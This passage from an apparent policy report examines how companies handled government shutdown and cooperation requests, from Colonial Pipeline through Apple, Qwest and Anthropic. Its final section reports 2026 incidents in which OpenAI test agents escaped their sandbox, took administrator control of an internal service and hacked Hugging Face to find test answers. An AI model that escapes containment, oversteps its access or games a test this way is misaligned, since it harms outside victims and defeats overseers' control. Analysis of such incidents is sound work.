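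Colonial most likely shut down the pipeline because it feared the attack would spread, and damage to its business systems, perhaps including billing, probably prolonged the shutdown. Under both explanations, Colonial was protecting itself. A pipeline accident would have harmed neighbors, but it would also have wrecked the company's main asset and exposed it to enormous claims.

The Colonial case shows that a large infrastructure company can stop within just over an hour when it fears for its own equipment. It is much weaker evidence that a company would stop to protect somebody else, because nobody asked Colonial to do that. Suppose DarkSide had been using Colonial's network to attack a refinery while the pipeline was safe, and CISA had asked Colonial to stop pumping until the refinery recovered. Colonial would have had to give up revenue and anger its customers for another firm's benefit.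 An AI developer whose model threatened other people's computers might face a choice more like this hypothetical one than the one Colonial faced.

At the same hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial's decisions on security spending before the attack had taken account of what an attack might do to consumers or the economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way", Blount replied, but he argued that protecting the pipeline had the same effect because the country depended on it. Colonial's interests and the public's do overlap, but a company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing losses to others.

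### Five and a half days without the pipeline

Colonial carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, or roughly 100 million gallons a day. It ran some local lines by hand within hours, but did not begin restarting the main system until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Over those five and a half days, the pipeline would normally have moved about 550 million gallons.

Drivers bought more gasoline than they needed because they didn't know how long the shutdown would last. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in lines at the pump. Senator Josh Hawley said nearly 16,000 gas stations ran out of fuel. Panic buying caused some of the shortages, so the shutdown alone would have emptied fewer stations. Blount said his main worry on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

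Colonial's operations team considered running the whole pipeline by hand but concluded that repairing the business systems would be faster. Many of the people who had once run pipelines without computers had retired. While the line was shut, Colonial kept the fuel under pressure, with employees reading gauges in the field, so that it could restart sooner.

On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate with the hackers. They had demanded $4.8 million in their ransom note, an amount that would double to $9.6 million if the company delayed. The next day, outside negotiators paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million.

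It is unclear how much the payment helped. The hackers supplied a tool to unlock the files, which Blount said worked "to some degree" but was not perfect. In written answers published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Colonial called its backups critical to the quick recovery. Blount said in his defense that he could not have known this on the first evening, when nobody had yet seen the full damage or tested the backups.

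The company gave the FBI details of the hackers' bitcoin account on the Saturday afternoon, which later helped agents trace the money. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins, worth about $2.3 million by then, according to CBS News (2021). This was 85% of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

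Paying the ransom was also the clearest case of Colonial going against the government's advice. The FBI and CISA urge victims not to pay because ransoms finance further attacks, and Blount knew this. In written answers, the company said it had not told officials on the first day's calls that it meant to pay, because it had not yet decided. It regarded the decision as its own, and legally it was, as long as DarkSide was not under American sanctions. Blount said he had put the country's interests first by trying to restore the fuel supply quickly. The payment also served the company, and some of the harm from it would fall on future victims of ransomware.

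### Help without a takeover

The federal government focused on easing the shortage and helping Colonial recover. It never took control of the pipeline or ordered the company to restart it.

The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response. Blount briefed the department at least once a day, with other agencies on the same call, so Colonial could report on repairs and the fuel market once rather than separately to half a dozen regulators. The FBI and CISA handled the investigation separately. Blount found the arrangement so useful that he asked Congress to provide a single point of contact for future attacks.

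Meanwhile, officials suspended rules that made it harder to move fuel by other routes:

- *Trucking.* The Department of Transportation let drivers carrying fuel work longer hours, and some trucks could carry heavier loads than usual.
- *Fuel standards.* The Environmental Protection Agency temporarily relaxed clean-air rules on gasoline blends in affected areas, so that suppliers could sell fuel that would not normally have met the local standard.
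- *Shipping.* The Department of Homeland Security waived the Jones Act for particular shipments. That law normally reserves cargo between American ports for ships that Americans built, own and crew.

Agencies could act quickly because they were lifting restrictions, and the companies involved were happy to have them lifted. Trucks and ships could not replace a pipeline that carries 100 million gallons a day, but they could get some fuel to the places that needed it most. Nobody had to decide whether the government could force a private company to run a pipeline that its engineers considered unsafe.

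### Where cooperation was thin

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office within hours of finding the note but did not call CISA directly. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Senate in May that he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI hadn't brought it in. This mattered because CISA was best placed to turn one victim's evidence into warnings for other pipeline companies.

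Blount said Wales was wrong. In his account, the FBI told Colonial on the first call that it would include CISA in another call that day, so the company did not need to call CISA separately. CISA joined that call just after noon, about seven hours after the employee found the note. Colonial handed over addresses and other signs of the attack, and CISA passed some of them on to other companies. Blount insisted that Colonial would have called CISA if the FBI had not.

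His explanation is plausible, since the company had many calls to make and the FBI had promised to make the call to CISA. The delay also seems to have done little harm. But Colonial had no legal duty to tell CISA, which learned of an attack on the East Coast's main fuel supply only because Colonial had called the FBI and the FBI chose to pass the news on.

Colonial's preparations with the government had gaps too. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, also oversees pipeline security. The Washington Post reported that before the attack, TSA tried to schedule a voluntary review of Colonial's cybersecurity and the company put it off. Other reports said that Colonial had refused.

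Blount told the Senate committee that Colonial had never refused the review. He said the pandemic had delayed it at first, and that the company then wanted to wait until it had moved into a new building. Colonial had since scheduled the review for the end of July. Blount also doubted that the review would have prevented the attack, because it relied mainly on questions about the company's systems and probably would not have uncovered the forgotten account.

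He may be right about the account, but a company can postpone a voluntary review for reasons that seem sensible each time and never have one. TSA could have required Colonial to improve its security, as it did soon afterwards, but it had chosen to rely on voluntary measures, so the company was under little pressure to schedule the review.

Blount couldn't tell senators whether Colonial belonged to an ISAC, though a chief executive might reasonably leave that to technical staff. Colonial had taken part in cyberattack exercises, but its emergency plan included nothing about whether to pay a ransom, so it had to decide within hours, during the emergency.

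### From advice to orders

TSA's voluntary approach to pipeline cybersecurity ended three weeks after the attack. The agency's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) took effect on 28 May and applied to companies whose pipelines or liquefied gas facilities TSA had identified as critical. They had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, compare their defenses with TSA's recommendations and plan how to fix any gaps. They also had to report cyber incidents to CISA, so a call to the FBI like Colonial's would no longer have been enough.

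Blount said that Colonial already complied with the new rules and that its conduct since 7 May had matched them almost exactly. If so, the first directive required little more of Colonial than it had already done, and its main effect was to require other companies to do as much.

TSA soon went further, and it has since revised the directives several times.

| Directive | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
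| Pipeline-2021-01 | May 2021 | Made companies report incidents, appoint a coordinator and review their defenses |
| Pipeline-2021-02 | July 2021 | Added specific protections against attacks |
| Revised 2021-02 | July 2022 | Set security results and gave companies more choice of method |
| Pipeline-2021-02E | July 2024 | Renewed the requirements with amendments |
| Pipeline-2021-02F | May 2025 | Replaced 02E |

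The second directive, announced in TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators* (2021), ordered companies to adopt "urgently needed" protections. A year later, TSA (2022) described a new version as performance-based rather than prescriptive, and said it had drawn on extensive advice from the industry and CISA. Under a performance-based rule, the agency sets the result and lets the company propose a way to achieve it, instead of telling the company which measures to take.

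One of the required results addresses Colonial's problem. Companies must divide their networks so that the control system can keep working safely if hackers get into the business network. A supervisor who could trust that separation would have much less reason to stop the whole pipeline over a ransom note in the office.

TSA still depended on the operators' engineers, who knew where the two networks connected, but a company could no longer decline to take part.

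TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) covered protective measures, emergency plans and testing. Dragos, an industrial security firm that Colonial hired after the attack, summarizes the next version of the directive in *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). That version took effect on 3 May 2025. Each company must write a plan that identifies its most important computer systems and sets out how it will separate its networks, control access and monitor for intruders.

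These rules are compulsory but temporary. TSA could act within three weeks in 2021 because its directives need no public comment period. But a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, and TSA has also given its directives expiry dates. DHS (2025) reported that the board ratified one of the two 2024 renewals in June of that year and the other in August.

TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, but in early 2026, nearly five years after the attack, an emergency measure was still the main basis for federal cybersecurity rules on pipelines. In a supporting document dated 2 January, the agency asked for another extension of its authority to collect the information it needs to run the program, because the existing approval was due to expire at the end of February (TSA, 2026). TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*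 says the new approval would allow the mandatory requirements to continue.

The Colonial attack was also one of the events behind CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which also covers other industries, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). As of 28 September 2026, companies were still waiting for the law's final rule, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

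### A penalty for being unready

On 5 May 2022, a year after the attack, a different regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued Colonial a notice of probable violations and proposed penalties of $986,400. The largest part concerned Colonial's preparations for running the pipeline by hand. Safety rules require operators to have a tested plan for how employees will communicate during manual operation. PHMSA said Colonial's lack of such a plan had worsened the supply problems and their effects on the public.

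The law firm Vinson & Elkins criticized the case in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. The firm questioned whether forcing a company to operate its pipeline manually would serve safety when the company would rather assess the situation first. It also suggested that PHMSA might be stretching its safety powers to achieve the political goal of reducing fuel shortages.

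This objection has some merit. A supervisor who expects a regulator to blame the company for empty gas stations may hesitate to stop the pipeline, which could be disastrous if hackers are in the control system. But PHMSA criticized the company's preparation, not its decision to stop. A company that has practiced manual operation can shut down its computers and still deliver some fuel, so stopping does less harm to the company and the public. Such practice should make a supervisor more willing to stop, as long as the regulator does not punish the shutdown itself.

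PHMSA's proposed penalty was also less than a quarter of the ransom, and small for a company that, according to Hawley, had paid its owners $670 million in dividends in 2018. The continuing duties under TSA's directives probably matter more to a pipeline company's budget. The directives govern how the company prepares for an attack and whom it must tell, but the operator still decides whether to stop the pumps during an attack.

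## What happened when the government asked companies to act against their own interests?

Colonial stopped its pipeline to protect itself, without being asked. The closest American precedent for an off switch that companies operate at the government's request is Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), a plan agreed with wireless carriers for cutting mobile phone service in a crisis. It requires fairly little of the carriers, so disputes over surveillance, a locked iPhone, hacked telephone networks and military AI give a better idea of what companies do when a request threatens their business or principles.

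### An agreed way to switch off mobile phones

In July 2005 bombers attacked London's transport system. American authorities suspected that similar attacks might follow in New York, so they had mobile service cut in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels. They told neither the carriers nor the public beforehand. According to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, the result was disorder for both government and industry at a time when people most needed to communicate. (NSTAC is a committee that advises the president on telecommunications and includes executives of the large carriers.)

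NSTAC set up a task force that August. It wanted the government to "speak with one voice", so that a carrier would receive one verified decision instead of calls from several agencies. In March 2006 the National Communications System, then the federal body for emergency communications, approved SOP 303.

Suppose police in Chicago find a bomb wired to a mobile phone near a rail tunnel. Under SOP 303, the state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee, or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security decides whether to cut service. A police chief or a mayor would have to go through one of them. The request then goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office for emergency telecommunications that dates from 1984. The center confirms that the request is genuine, asks the official a prepared series of questions to test whether a shutdown is necessary, and notifies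 the carriers in the area, which switch off service. A similar process restores it when the danger has passed. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area.

The New American, a magazine, reported that court papers describe SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process" and that the carriers had agreed to stop service when asked. A carrier that refused would apparently break an understanding with the government but not a law, unless the president invoked section 706 of the Communications Act, the wartime power over communications networks.

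The carriers had reasons to like SOP 303. An hour without service in one tunnel costs them almost nothing, and receiving requests through a single verified caller protects them from hoaxes and from officials who exceed their powers. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for views on wireless shutdowns in 2012, the carriers' trade group, CTIA, supported keeping it, while the carrier MetroPCS approved of it in general but wanted changes. Carriers would find a citywide shutdown much harder to accept, since it would also stop people from calling 911.

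### The fight over secrecy

The government never published SOP 303. In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, asked for the full text, including the questions the coordinating center puts to officials. The Department of Homeland Security replied in August that it could find no such records. It located the document only after EPIC appealed, and in June 2013, during a lawsuit, it released a copy with most of the text removed.

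Freedom of information law lets an agency withhold law enforcement records if their release could endanger "any individual". The Department of Homeland Security argued that bombers who understood SOP 303 could defeat it, endangering anyone near a bomb. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge James Boasberg (2013) found this argument too broad, because the people at risk could be anyone in the United States. He ordered the department to release the text, but suspended the order so that the government could appeal.

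The appeals court in Washington reversed him in February 2015. According to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the judges accepted that an attacker who learned how the center verifies callers might impersonate an official and get a network shut down or switched back on. The Department of Homeland Security released a somewhat fuller version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The rest of the text stayed secret, but the government had to pay $20,145 of its opponent's legal fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*.

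The worry about impersonation is serious, and it would apply to AI developers too. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could do great damage with a convincing phone call asking a company to turn off a model that hospitals and banks use. But keeping the center's questions secret prevents the public from judging whether they are demanding or a formality.

Civil liberties groups objected more fundamentally that SOP 303 involves no court at any stage. In *Reply Comments of Public Knowledge, Center for Democracy and Technology*, Siy, Feld and colleagues (2012) argued that an agency should have to persuade a judge before cutting service, because a shutdown silences every lawful caller in the area. They would let an agency act alone in an extreme emergency, but only briefly, and it would have to seek a judge's approval immediately afterwards and tell the public what it had done. They also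 discussed a California bill that would have required a judge's order for such a shutdown and given carriers that relied on the order in good faith a complete defense against lawsuits. Carriers might well have welcomed that defense, since a request alone does not provide it.

### Whether anyone has used it

There is no documented case of the government invoking SOP 303. People most often connect it with an event in San Francisco on 11 August 2011, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to hinder a protest over a police shooting. The Clearinghouse's summary says that BART "supposedly" used SOP 303, but the evidence points to a local decision. Siy and colleagues cited emails in which BART's spokesman proposed the shutdown at 2:20 that morning and the staff approved it a few hours later, after discussing it for 15 to 30 minutes. Their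 account does not mention the state's adviser or the coordinating center.

According to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks* and the Benton Foundation's *Government Didn't Shut Down Cell Service in Boston*, the government did not shut down Boston's mobile networks after the Marathon bombing in April 2013, although some reports said it had. Officials can sometimes disrupt mobile service without the carriers' help. Siy and colleagues cited press reports that federal authorities jammed signals in downtown Washington during the 2009 presidential inauguration.

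It is unclear whether SOP 303 is still in force. The coordinating center still exists, and CISA's *National Coordinating Center for Communications* lists it among the agency's programs. The redacted copy in the Clearinghouse's files dates from September 2009. The procedure might work badly now, because nobody has visibly used or updated it in years and the carriers have since merged and changed their staff and equipment.

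### Qwest and the telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) asked telephone companies for records of their customers' calls without a court order, a much more sensitive request than cutting phone service in a tunnel for an hour. Qwest, a large telephone company in the western states, reportedly refused.

Joseph Nacchio, who ran Qwest at the time, claimed that the NSA made its request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks of 11 September. In an interview with Attkisson (2021), in *How the NSA allegedly bullied phone companies to spy on US citizens*, he said that he offered to help if the agency showed him its legal authority, and that he gave the same answer each time it came back over the following months. He was partly worried about lawsuits, saying "I can be sued civilly but the government can't." In a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights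 group, USA Today reported in 2006 that, according to its sources, Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to take its proposal to the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance, and the agency had refused.

Nacchio's account needs some caution because he made the claim about the February meeting while appealing a conviction for insider trading. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*, he argued that he had expected valuable government contracts in 2001 and that Qwest lost them because he refused, so the timing mattered to his defense. The Washington Times (2006) reported that his own lawyer had earlier placed the request in the fall of 2001, and emptywheel's *Did the NSA Ask for Data Mining Before or After 9/11* (2007) noted that this could put it after the attacks. There may have been more than one request. The accounts agree that Qwest refused because it had seen no proper legal authority,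 but the main evidence that the government punished Qwest is Nacchio's own word.

USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had complied with a government request for calling data. According to Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006), Verizon and BellSouth denied providing the data, while AT&T spoke of an obligation to assist government agencies.

The best evidence of how companies behaved comes from inside the agency. A 2009 draft of the NSA Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* covers the surveillance program that President Bush authorized on 4 October 2001. It identifies the companies only by letters, so it can't confirm Qwest's story. NSA staff told them that taking part was voluntary, and their answers varied widely:

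| Company | What the NSA wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Call content, call records and internet data | Asked how they could help before the program began; agreed within days |
| C | The same | Agreed within days; in 2003 asked the attorney general for a written opinion and a directive to comply |
| D | Help from an internet provider | Gave a small amount of help, then stopped in 2003 |
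| E | Call records for security at the 2002 Winter Olympics | Its chief executive agreed; its general counsel later decided against |
| F | Email content | Reportedly agreed, then did not take part because of liability |
| G | Not stated | Wanted an outside lawyer's opinion; the NSA withdrew |

The NSA sent companies 147 letters over five years asking for help with the surveillance program it began after the September 11 attacks. The early letters stated that the president had authorized the program and that the attorney general had agreed it was lawful. Companies grew more careful as the shock of the attacks faded. After the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, one provider told the NSA that it would rather have a court order than keep handing over call records at the president's request. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court signed such an order in May 2006, and the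 NSA kept collecting much the same records.

A company may prefer an order to a request even when it is willing to cooperate, because an order shifts much of the legal risk, and some of the public blame, from the company to the government.

### Immunity after the fact

Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the telephone companies once the program became public. Existing wiretapping law would have protected the companies if they had acted under a court order or the certification that the law allows. Qwest had reportedly asked the NSA to seek a court order.

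Congress protected the other companies from lawsuits in July 2008. According to *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), the attorney general could certify to a court either that a company had not helped with the program, or that it had helped between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 after receiving written assurance that the president had authorized the program and officials had found it lawful. The judge then had to dismiss the lawsuit if "substantial evidence" supported the certificate. The NSA's letters therefore helped the companies that had kept them. If any company helped in the spring of 2001, as Nacchio's dates would imply, this immunity would not cover it for those months.

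Supporters of immunity argued that companies would stop helping in future emergencies if the government left them to face the lawsuits alone. Senator Russ Feingold replied that companies would learn to ignore the law if they were given a "get out of jail free" card. Both predictions are plausible, because a company that remembers the immunity granted in 2008 has less to fear from agreeing to an urgent request, including an improper one.

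The federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the telecom companies' immunity in December 2011, in 33 combined cases, according to JURIST's *US appeals court upholds telecom company immunity law* (2011). On the same day it revived lawsuits against the government. In 2015 another appeals court ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorized the bulk collection of Americans' call records, even though the intelligence court had approved it, and Congress ended the practice that year. Qwest's refusal had probably left its customers better off.

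### Apple and the locked iPhone

Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone even after a court ordered it to. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but it couldn't get past the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

Apple had already given investigators data from the killer's online backups. The FBI wanted Apple to write a special version of the phone's software without those protections, so that agents could try every passcode quickly. On 16 February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, the 1789 law that Microsoft uses to bind domain registries in botnet cases.

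Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published his refusal the same day. Apple told the court that six to ten employees could do the work in two to four weeks. But its main objections were that Congress had never given judges such a power, that forcing its engineers to write code violated their freedom of speech, and that a tool for one phone would endanger all the others, because criminals might steal it and other governments would demand it. Apple also sold its phones partly on their security, so refusing served its commercial interest as well as its principles.

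The government answered that it was asking for help with a single phone, whose owner, the county, had agreed to the search. Its need was real because nobody could rule out that the phone held the names of accomplices. Judges disagreed about the law, and at the end of February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request for an iPhone in a drug case.

No higher court decided the matter. A day before the hearing in March, the Justice Department asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. In 2018 the department's inspector general found that the FBI had not looked hard enough for other methods before telling the court that it needed Apple's help. The dispute lasted six weeks, which was tolerable because the attackers were dead and the FBI had the phone. That would be too long to wait if an AI system were doing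 new damage every hour.

### Slow repairs after Salt Typhoon

No carrier publicly refused to cooperate with the government in responding to Salt Typhoon, security researchers' name for the Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone networks. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine victims, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers had collected records of many people's calls, listened to some political figures' calls, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

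Officials wanted the carriers to remove the hackers and rebuild their defenses, which meant replacing old equipment and closing convenient connections across huge networks that had grown through mergers. But much of the harm from the breaches fell on the people whose calls the hackers had monitored. In December 2024, federal agencies published technical advice, which carriers could ignore. That month, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were clear of the hackers.

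In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC tried to make the request a legal requirement. It ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and it proposed requiring them to certify each year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. The industry objected that the FCC had misread the law.

On 20 November 2025, the FCC, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. Carr called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointed to steps carriers had voluntarily promised, such as patching equipment faster, tightening access to it and sharing more threat information. Anna Gomez, who voted against the withdrawal, said promises without enforcement would not keep out the next state-backed hackers.

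Carr reasonably argued that a general duty to be secure gives engineers very little guidance. But voluntary promises are useful to the public only if somebody can check them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to check the carriers' promises by asking for the security assessments Mandiant had carried out for AT&T and Verizon after the intrusions. Mandiant did not provide them, and in February 2026 Cantwell accused the two carriers of blocking their release and called for their chief executives to testify.

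A company has good reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses, but much less reason to withhold it from a confidential review by Congress or a regulator. Without such a review, outsiders can't tell whether the carriers finished the repairs, stopped halfway or simply have a report that reads badly.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In 2026 the government put Anthropic, an AI developer, under the kind of pressure Nacchio said he had faced. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its model, Claude, on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

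On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February, saying that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

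The department argued that the law already restricts surveillance and that elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools. This is a strong argument about who should make these decisions, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier, since the department could have bought from another company.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The government did not use the Defense Production Act.

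Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the president's instruction and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In April, then, Anthropic was shut out of Defense Department contracts but could still work with civilian agencies. The wider ban did not last, and by July the administration was using the company's Mythos model in Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for cyber threats.

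In this dispute, the developer wanted more restraint than the government did, whereas in an emergency shutdown the government would be the one asking for restraint. The dispute is good evidence that an AI company will sometimes give up revenue for a principle, but it doesn't show that the same company would switch off a profitable model if officials asked.

### Principle, cost and delay

| Dispute | Request | Company's interest | Legal power behind the request | Outcome |
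|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, 2001 | Hand over call records | Avoid lawsuits; protect customers; win federal contracts | The president's claimed authority; no court order | Refused; other carriers reportedly complied |
| Apple, 2016 | Write software to unlock a phone | Keep its products secure and trusted | Court order under the All Writs Act, which Apple contested | Refused; the FBI got in another way |
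| Carriers after Salt Typhoon, 2024–26 | Remove hackers and strengthen networks | Avoid expense and embarrassment | FCC ruling from January to November 2025 | Promised improvements; released no assessments |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Drop two limits on military use | Keep its limits; keep the contract | Contracting power; threat of the Defense Production Act | Refused; lost defense work and sued |

Executives' explanations are a poor guide to whether a company refused on principle or out of self-interest, because a refusal on principle sounds better. What the company stood to lose is a better guide. Anthropic gave up a large customer and risked losing others, which is difficult to explain by money alone, although the stand may also have pleased its staff and some of its customers. Apple's refusal protected its brand as well as its users. Nacchio cited both the law and the danger of being sued.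 Company F refused because of liability, according to the NSA. The government can often overcome that kind of refusal with a court order or a promise of immunity, but neither would have satisfied Apple or Anthropic.

Delay is harder to deal with than open refusal because officials may not recognize it. Company E's chief executive agreed to help in February 2002, and the company sent a written proposal eight days later. Discussions were still going on in 2003, long after the Olympics it was supposed to help protect had ended, when its lawyer said no. Company E may not have acted in bad faith, since large companies often take months to settle a legal question. When Apple openly refused, by contrast, the FBI knew on the first day that it needed another plan.

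When a company refused, the government usually found another that could help. Other carriers had call records, an outside firm could open the iPhone, and OpenAI was willing to supply the military. Each refusal therefore had less effect, and the courts did not have to decide how far the government's powers reach. Officials would have fewer alternatives if they needed an AI developer to stop a model running in the developer's own data center.

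## What did AI companies do when their own systems broke out in 2026?

OpenAI disclosed two major containment breaches in 2026. After each one, it shut down the model responsible and paused training of its most advanced models. Both pauses covered research and internal work, not products already on sale. Meta and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents that summer, and Anthropic said it did not need to pause. There is no public sign that officials asked any of the three companies to halt, so the companies appear to have made these decisions themselves.

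### Warnings OpenAI missed

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests how well the model can break into computers, to learn what safeguards it needs. The company runs the tests in a *sandbox*, a group of isolated virtual computers that should keep the model away from the internet and the company's other systems. The models work as *agents*, meaning they choose and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards during the tests to see everything a model can do.

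OpenAI had several warnings that its sandbox was failing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test. They advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

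On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, and closed the gaps it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

The managers who handled the crash didn't realize how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. The decision of 27 June is the most worrying, because the staff on call already knew that agents were misusing an internal service, and OpenAI could have stopped the test with very little disruption, since no customer depended on it. The staff may have been slow to see a danger because the purpose of the test was to make models hack.

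### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the test they were taking. They also got into accounts or systems at several other services. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

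Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced the attack and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had collected, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings and worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

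| Who | What they learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | 27 June: agents were misusing an internal service | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Hugging Face | By 16 July: an AI system had attacked it; 20 July: the system was OpenAI's | Its own investigation, then OpenAI |
| FBI | Before OpenAI understood its own role: Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement |
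| OpenAI's security team | 19 July: agents were attacking OpenAI's systems; 20 July: they had probably attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring, then Hugging Face |
| The public | 16 July: the attack; 21 July: OpenAI's responsibility | Announcements by each company |
| CISA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No date in OpenAI's account of its response | Unclear |

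People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI didn't notice what its agent had done until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Reuters also reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke on or around 20 July, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters*. OpenAI dates its first contact to 17 July, but that inquiry was about its own data, so both accounts could be roughly right.

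The alert of 19 July came six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face could not have asked OpenAI to stop the attack in time, because neither company knew whose agents were carrying it out. Officials relying on voluntary coordination would have had the same problem, because they need to know which company to call.

OpenAI's account of its first response describes contacts with Hugging Face, outside experts such as the security firm CrowdStrike, and the maker of the internal software that the agents had exploited, but mentions no federal agency. OpenAI may have told CISA or the Commerce Department privately, but CIRCIA's rule on reporting cyber incidents was not yet in force, so it did not require OpenAI to report. The FBI apparently heard from the victim, much as CISA had learned of the Colonial Pipeline attack from the FBI.

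Members of Congress reacted within days. On 31 July Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI about the limits of its safeguards and the security of its tests. Other members proposed laws requiring an off switch.

The only known federal request to slow OpenAI down that summer came in June, before the attack. The Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A request about selling a new product is quite different from a request to switch off a system that is already causing harm.

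### The first pause

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all internal runs of the test that had gone wrong and cut many research machines off from the internet. By 23 July it had shut down all known work on the research model's family and locked away the models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

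OpenAI took ten days from the alert to switch off the last version it knew of, even though it wanted to and the model had no customers. A company that runs a popular model in many data centers would have much more to track down.

OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The two-week pause covered the latest models that OpenAI planned to release. The company announced it only afterwards, on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point, while staff used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

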